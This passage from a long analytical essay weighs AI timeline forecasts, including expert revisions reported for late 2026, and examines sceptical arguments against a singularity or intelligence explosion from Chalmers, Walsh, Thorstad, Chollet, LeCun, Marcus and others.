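| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
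| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. Todd did better than most experts but was also far off on some questions. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

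Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread early scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score that has just doubled suggests rapid improvement.

These misses suggest that the 2042 and 2050 dates are too late, but not by how much. Forecasters can underestimate test scores and still be right that AI is slow to change the world, and most of them correctly predicted that it would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The misses on revenue and mathematics are harder to explain this way, because neither forecast was about a benchmark.

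Company leaders were the main group to predict progress too early, and they were only slightly off. According to Todd, a good rule would have been to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

Forecast dates have also moved later at times. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date for automating every occupation moved from the late 2130s in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, although AI improved enormously between the two surveys. During 2025 many experts moved their dates for AGI later, as Kokotajlo did, and then moved them earlier again in 2026. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), from 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. Opinion seems to follow the latest few models quite closely, so part of any sudden shift may reverse.

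### The revisions of November 2026

Paul Christiano made one of the largest revisions. In 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that there was a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. The first figure averages 2% to 3% a year. In November 2026 he told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development did not slow, according to extracts in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. His estimate for a single year had risen more than tenfold, though the two forecasts may not describe exactly the same event.

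Christiano named two developments from the previous two months that had changed his view: how well AI now does research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and what METR and Anthropic had reported about Anthropic's pace. He added that a year earlier AI was already advancing faster than he had forecast, so METR's report can't explain all of the change.

His figure is a personal estimate rather than the result of a calculation. In the first of three public lectures in Toronto that month (reproduced in Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), he said that nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar past events from which to calculate the risk of an AI takeover, and that any number expresses "someone's subjective opinion".

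His argument rests largely on mathematics, where he thinks AI produced more advances in October than the previous decade had. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but pointed out that companies are also trying much harder to automate it. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years. That is hard to reconcile with the likelihood that growth in spending on chips will soon slow.

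Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and thinks 2027 is plausible. He cites METR's report and OpenAI's figures on its own staff. Over the summer, the OpenAI researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. The increase shows that they find agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much more research they produced.

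Current AI proves theorems well but shows little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand something, whereas an AI company mostly wants a training method that works, even if nobody knows why. His example is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas, so a system that kept combining known ideas might have found it.

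The example also supports the other side's argument. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer is the improvement whose benefits depend most on scale, so a system that had found it among thousands of other combinations would still have needed large experiments to recognise it as the best.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work. He still thinks models lose a lot of productivity because they can't learn on the job as people do.

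These revisions are not independent. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of AI 2027, helped Patel research and write his essay, and Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project all relied on METR. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, had been warning that AI might overtake people within ten years. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that he now tells audiences Christiano puts it at perhaps 18 months, which Hinton calls "terrifying", and that he planned to tell European leaders the same in Dublin on 13 November. Because Hinton was repeating Christiano's estimate, it should not be counted as a second expert opinion.

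Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline instead of one possibility, and says that a plan should also work if superintelligence takes longer.

Ege Erdil, co-author of the case for explosive economic growth, debated Kokotajlo in late November. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% has little effect on what governments should do now.

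Scott Alexander's estimate, which predates the autumn's news, falls between those of the two camps. In June 2026 he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that there was a 25% chance of AI being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He called the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his model.

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a joint paper on the pace of AI. Its most concrete date, reported by the Brazilian magazine Exame, is mid-2028, by which time some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months. METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete is roughly consistent with that date. If the length doubles every four months, it reaches about three working months at the end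 of 2027, which leaves half a year to allow for real research being harder than the tests. The paper's wording is cautious, perhaps because academics and employees of rival companies all had to accept it.

### Why surveys and insiders are two decades apart

Part of the gap exists because the forecasts are about different events. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to do AI research, whereas the machines in AI Impacts' main question must also repair roofs and look after the elderly more cheaply than people do. Erdil takes an explosion before 2029 seriously, yet his median for full automation is 2040. But definitions can't explain the whole gap, because the Forecasting Research Institute's question excludes jobs that are mainly physical and its experts still said 2050.

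Comparing medians also makes the disagreement look larger than it is. In 2023, AI researchers on average gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2027. Forecasters at AI Futures now give 35% to 65% for AI that outperforms experts at all cognitive work before 2028. Their probabilities are 3.5 to 6.5 times as high, which is a serious disagreement, but the surveyed researchers did not rule out an early date.

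AI Impacts' latest answers are also two years old. In December 2024 the best time horizon was about 40 minutes, and by spring 2026 it was at least 16 hours. The 50% date moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two surveys. If it has kept moving at that rate, researchers asked today would say about 2034. That is only a rough guess, and the same adjustment doesn't apply to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered after Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

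People inside the companies know things that the panels don't. In October 2026, Patel told the economist Tyler Cowen about someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) recounts that this person said the forecast was "not just vibes" but wouldn't describe the evidence. METR's later report on Anthropic is a good reason to take such claims seriously. Under Todd's rule for company leaders, the nine months would become nine to 27, which would put the date between July 2027 and January 2029.

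Selection affects both survey respondents and insiders. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the leading companies now publish less, so its surveys probably include too few of the people who build the most advanced models. People who expect superintelligence soon have more reason to join an AI company or work on AI safety, so insiders would tend to give early dates even if they had seen no private data.

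Their incentives also differ. Employees of AI companies often own shares, which look more attractive if the date is early. Academics and panellists gain little from any particular date, but they also lose nothing if 2050 is wrong, since nobody can check it for decades. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on the committee that oversees safety at OpenAI, yet he argues that AI companies should probably slow down now, which would cost OpenAI money. He has also spent much of his career on AI safety, and early dates make that work seem more urgent.

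## Arguments that no singularity will happen

Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that a takeoff can happen. Many of their objections apply to an argument that the philosopher David Chalmers set out in 2010.

### The argument the critics attack

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" is more intelligent than anyone. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues from three premises:

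- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

In Chalmers's argument for a singularity, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so all three premises could be true without a vertical takeoff. Chalmers also allows for "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop developing AI.

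The second premise requires a method of making AI that people can improve. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the method to get ever cleverer children. Copying a human brain in software may have the same drawback. Chalmers thought people could improve a learning program, because programmers can improve almost any program.

The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence rises more than a hundredfold in 49 generations, so the thesis only has to hold for about that many.

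Chalmers gives another version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It applies to any ability where having more of it makes a system better at building systems that have it, which may be true of programming. This answers the objection that intelligence isn't a single measurable thing. But it also allows for an explosion in programming ability without a similar increase in most other abilities.

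Some philosophers reject the first premise. John Searle, for example, argued that a program could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this objection by judging intelligence only by behaviour, because machines that did superintelligent work would transform the world even if they did not understand it.

The more relevant critics accept, at least for the sake of argument, that machines may match people, but dispute what would happen next. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis, though later critics have.

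### Gains that shrink

Chalmers thought diminishing returns might be the most serious obstacle of this kind. In his example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains total only about 21%, however many generations follow. The computer scientist Toby Walsh gives a similar example in which intelligence at most doubles (Walsh, 2016, *The Singularity May Never Be Near*).

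In both examples, the gain halves each time, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. The table shows where intelligence levels off if the first gain is 10%.

| Size of each gain compared with the one before | Final intelligence, as a multiple of the start |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 2.7 |
| 95% | 7 |
| 98% | 130 |
| 100% | No limit |

Diminishing returns of this kind are therefore a sound objection to infinite growth, but they still allow a very large finite jump. To rule out that jump as well, a critic has to show that the gains shrink quickly.

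In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the history of research to argue that discoveries get harder to make, much as fishing a pond gets harder once the easy fish are caught. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems being studied, not from who studies them.

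That is probably right, but better AI makes AI researchers better at their work, which new drugs don't do for drug researchers. The drug figures measure how fast the problem gets harder, but not the feedback that might compensate. Estimates of r for software include both, and they range from below 1 to above it. Thorstad himself grants that diminishing returns may not stop research from going "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge.

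Ramez Naam, quoted by the essayist Gwern, calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. This figure assumes that a mind at the team's level can design nothing more intelligent than itself, but the team in his example built an AI twice as intelligent. Starting from what the team achieved, the same square law would let the AI design a successor about 1.4 times as intelligent as itself, and later generations would keep improving until they levelled off at four times the team's intelligence.

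### Limits from physics and computation

Walsh argues that physical laws limit any thinking machine, and that intelligence may have other limits nobody has discovered. Thorstad gives the example of computer chips, whose transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers agrees that such limits exist, but thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to them. Walsh replies that there is little reason to assume the limits are far above human intelligence either.

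Chalmers has the better case. Evolution had to fit the brain inside a skull and run it on about 20 watts, while the largest AI data centre uses about 946 million watts. Brains and AI might still reach a similar limit, but only by coincidence.

Walsh also argues that greater computing speed helps little with some problems. If each extra item in a puzzle doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items. No computer of the usual kind can solve certain problems at all, however fast. But people face the same limits, and they use approximate solutions. Walsh replies that approximations have limits too. These limits mean a superintelligence would fail at many things, but they don't show that designing better AI is one of them.

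### From doing a task to improving AI

Walsh thinks one of his strongest arguments is that being good at a task differs from being able to get better at it. By 2016, AI had become much better at recognising speech because people had improved its learning methods. This progress had not helped it improve those methods itself. He adds that people find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better learners in general.

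His example is out of date, since METR guessed that AI caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. But his distinction still matters, because Claude Opus 4.8's two rejected research projects showed that an AI can do all the engineering and still not be good at research.

Two of Walsh's other arguments are weaker. The first is that speed alone doesn't bring intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Nick Bostrom's reply that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person, and Kaj Sotala's that better mental representations could also improve the quality of its thought. Sotala's reply is more relevant, because Walsh already accepts that machines are fast. The AI that would start a takeoff would also be more like an expert than a dog, and an expert who thinks faster gets more done.

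Walsh also objects that human intelligence is nothing special, so nothing dramatic need happen when machines pass it. But the human level does matter in one way, because people do the AI research now and AI could take it over at roughly that level. Walsh accepts that some level of intelligence might be a tipping point, but says we can't assume that people are intelligent enough to build a machine that reaches it. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) answers all six of Walsh's arguments. Yampolskiy had made similar arguments in 2015, but still leans towards thinking a singularity will happen.

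Thorstad's best criticism of Chalmers is that his evidence for the proportionality thesis is weak. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, who invented nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also notes that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability are different things. Chalmers's other version of the thesis, which covers any self-improving ability, avoids the second objection but not the first, so he would still need other evidence that the thesis would hold for dozens of generations.

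Thorstad is less convincing about Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* calculates the rate of AI improvement as the effort spent on it divided by its difficulty. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. The model assumes that difficulty falls as intelligence rises, and Bostrom supports this assumption with the history of computer hardware. Thorstad replies that progress in chips needed an 18-fold increase in research.

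But that figure is the increase in research per doubling, while Bostrom's "difficulty" is the effort needed for one more unit of capability. Over the same period, the number of transistors added by each doubling rose about two-million-fold, so research per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000, roughly as Bostrom's model requires.

Thorstad argues more convincingly that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of transistors. The number on a leading chip rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He notes that in chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

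Thorstad wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible measure of intelligence that grew exponentially. METR's time horizon, published the next year, is a candidate. It has grown exponentially, and faster than the computing power used to train leading models, though better methods account for some of the difference. Thorstad could reply that the length of a task doesn't measure intelligence, but the same objection would apply to chess ratings.

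### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, published an essay in 2017 arguing against an intelligence explosion. Mind Matters (2018) cites it as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but Lifeboat Foundation's repost has the milder title *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which fits his arguments better.

He argues that a brain is only one part of the system that solves problems. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes his summary that our surroundings limit our intelligence more than our brains do, and that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. A brilliant child who grew up alone in a forest would never discover calculus.

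In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees that no mind works independently of its surroundings. But he points out that human brains do far better than other primates' brains in a huge range of surroundings, including the Moon, where evolution never tested them. A better brain can therefore make a large difference even though culture matters too.

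Language models weaken Chollet's argument further, because they can learn from much of what civilisation has written down without having to rebuild that knowledge first. The argument still applies to things nobody has written down, which AI can learn only through experiments. In AI research, those experiments require computing power, so the argument then depends on how much is available.

Chollet also observes that no single person, among the billions who have lived, has designed an intelligence greater than their own. But no single person has designed an airliner from scratch either. Companies use thousands of people to do that, and an AI company can use thousands of copies of a model, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem.

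François Chollet's best argument is that scientific progress has been roughly linear even though the number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he says that recursive self-improvement is real but usually doesn't cause an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

Linear progress from exponential effort doesn't rule out an explosion, though. Suppose each step of progress takes twice as much research as the one before, and people double their research effort for every step. Every step then takes the same time, and progress is linear. Now suppose AI does the research, and each step triples the amount it can do per year. Each step then takes two-thirds as long as the one before, and infinitely many steps take only three times as long as the first. If each step raised that amount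 by only half, progress would slow down. We can learn from the record of science how fast research gets harder, but not how much each step would add to the amount of research AI can do.

Some of the causes Chollet gives would also affect AI less than people. He says that scientists need longer training as knowledge grows, and that cooperation gets harder as a field gets larger. But a company can copy a trained model immediately. Even Thorstad accepts that AI is good at managing large amounts of knowledge, though he thinks easy discoveries would still run out.

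### Whether present methods can get there

Other critics say that current AI is the wrong kind of machine to produce a singularity. This challenges Chalmers's first premise only for the current method, since a different one could still lead to a singularity later.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made an early version of this argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that building software as capable as a person would first require a deep scientific understanding of human thought. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress towards that understanding, because the more closely scientists study the brain, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theories they need. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* describes their comparison with birds, whose anatomy alone doesn't explain how they fly.

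*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces Kurzweil's reply, in which he argued that the brain can't contain more design information than the genome, where it takes up only tens of millions of bytes. The brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must therefore, he argued, repeat simpler patterns. His argument shows that the design is compact, but a compact design can still be very hard to find.

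AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three routes in Allen's argument: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Language models come closest to the third. Engineers built them without a detailed theory of human thought and still can't fully explain how the models work. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong to think that capable software required such a theory. But they rejected only Kurzweil's date of 2045 and accepted that a singularity "might one day occur".

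Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no amount of text would teach a model that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but models could answer questions about this correctly within about a year.

He also argued in 2023 that errors build up as a model writes. If the chance of a fatal mistake is e at each word, the chance of getting through n words without one is

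(1 − e)^n

LeCun's formula implies that a model making one mistake per thousand words would complete 1,000 words correctly 37% of the time, but 10,000 words less than once in 20,000 attempts. Models now work for hours on tasks that involve writing far more than 10,000 words. The formula is correct if no mistake can be corrected, but models can check their work and try again.

LeCun's claim about the physical world has held up better. Robots still can't do most household jobs that a teenager could learn in an afternoon. He left Meta to start a company that builds "world models", systems that learn how physical surroundings behave. The French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026 that he still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

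Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4 came out. If he meant that progress would soon stop, he was wrong. But he was also complaining that the models were unreliable, and they still make mistakes that a careful person wouldn't. That year he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that by 2029 AI would manage no more than two of five tasks:

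- Watch a film and explain accurately what is going on.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description by someone who isn't an expert.
- Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Of the five tasks in Marcus's bet, AI has come closest to the last, translating mathematical proofs into formal language. GPT-6 Astra translated the Navier–Stokes proof, but that doesn't show it could translate any given proof. The cooking task is still far off, but Marcus could easily lose the bet even if AI never completes it, because AI needs to complete only three of the five.

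Marcus has long said that AI needs to combine neural networks with older, rule-based methods. He can fairly point out that the mathematical results relied on Lean, which is such a method, and that models also use rule-based methods when they write and run programs. But companies have now added what he said was missing, which weakens the claim that present methods can't succeed.

The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that models which learn from people won't do better than people. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes him in support of the sceptics. He was wrong about mathematics, where reinforcement learning rewards a correct proof whether or not a person could have written it. His argument may still apply to management or design, where nobody can easily check whether an answer is good.

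Chollet took a similar view of language models. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises an August 2024 talk in which he said that apparent progress on the models' weaknesses came from superficial, brittle fixes. He had designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to test whether a system can learn something new from a few examples. Thorstad suggests ARC as one possible measure of intelligence.

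The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of them. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, the best AI score was about 0.5% in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed to help the model manage its memory. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

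Chollet had changed his mind about some of this before those results. When OpenAI's o3 did well on an earlier version of ARC in December 2024, he called it a genuine breakthrough, and by 2025 he had shortened his estimate for general AI from about ten years to about five. He thinks reasoning models do something that plain language models can't. So his claim that language models wouldn't scale may still be right about plain language models, but it is no longer a reason to expect a long wait for general AI. His separate argument about bottlenecks would apply to any kind of AI.

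### Rival readings of history

Fisher and Severini argue that much of this dispute isn't about AI. They divide the participants into "transformationalists" and "skeptics" and find that the two camps disagree about whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovation will keep outpacing the obstacles to it.

The argument for a singularity dates back at least to 1909, when the American historian Henry Adams extended the growth in coal production to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. That date has passed, as have those predicted by some other forecasters.

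The sceptics' curves haven't always been more accurate. In 2005, Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at about 92% and still rising.

Fisher and Severini conclude that these questions may never have scientific answers. This is fair for curves that cover centuries, and for whether a machine "really" thinks. It is less convincing for whether innovation will outpace obstacles, because in AI research that question is close to asking whether r is above 1. Researchers can't measure r well yet, but companies could run experiments that would narrow the range of plausible values.

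Like Thorstad, they place the burden of proof on those who expect a transformation. Thorstad says that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and sustained growth over several factors of ten is an extraordinary claim. But a government deciding whether to prepare needs an estimate of how likely the transformation is, and a lack of proof doesn't provide one. They also warn, more practically, that belief in a coming transformation can help cause it, as companies and countries race to get there first.

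### What would change their minds

Of these people, only Marcus has published terms precise enough for a bet. The other entries in the table follow from each person's arguments.

| Who | Claim | What should make them concede |
|---|---|---|
| Walsh | Skill at tasks doesn't give AI the ability to improve itself | AI invents important new learning methods, and each generation's methods help at least as much as the last |
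| Chollet | Fixing one bottleneck exposes another | AI research keeps speeding up for several doublings with no more chips or staff |
| Thorstad | Fast growth can't last over several factors of ten | It does, on a measure of intelligence he accepts |
| LeCun | Language models can't reach human-level intelligence | A system built mainly on a language model learns new physical jobs as quickly as people do |
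| Marcus | AI is too unreliable and limited to be general | AI does three of his five tasks by 2029 |
| Chalmers | Better AI is proportionately better at designing AI | AI does all the research, nobody holds it back, and the gains still shrink quickly |
| AI Futures Project | A Superhuman AI Researcher would probably lead to superintelligence within a few years | A company uses one at full speed for several years without getting close |

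Thorstad would get his evidence only after most of the explosion had happened, too late for anyone who wants to prepare, and the AI Futures Project would get its evidence only some years after AI had taken over the research. A company could learn something sooner by giving a team of AI researchers a fixed number of chips for six months and measuring whether each improvement made the next one easier or harder to find. One trial wouldn't settle the argument, but rapidly shrinking gains would support Thorstad and Chollet, and growing gains would be strong evidence against them.
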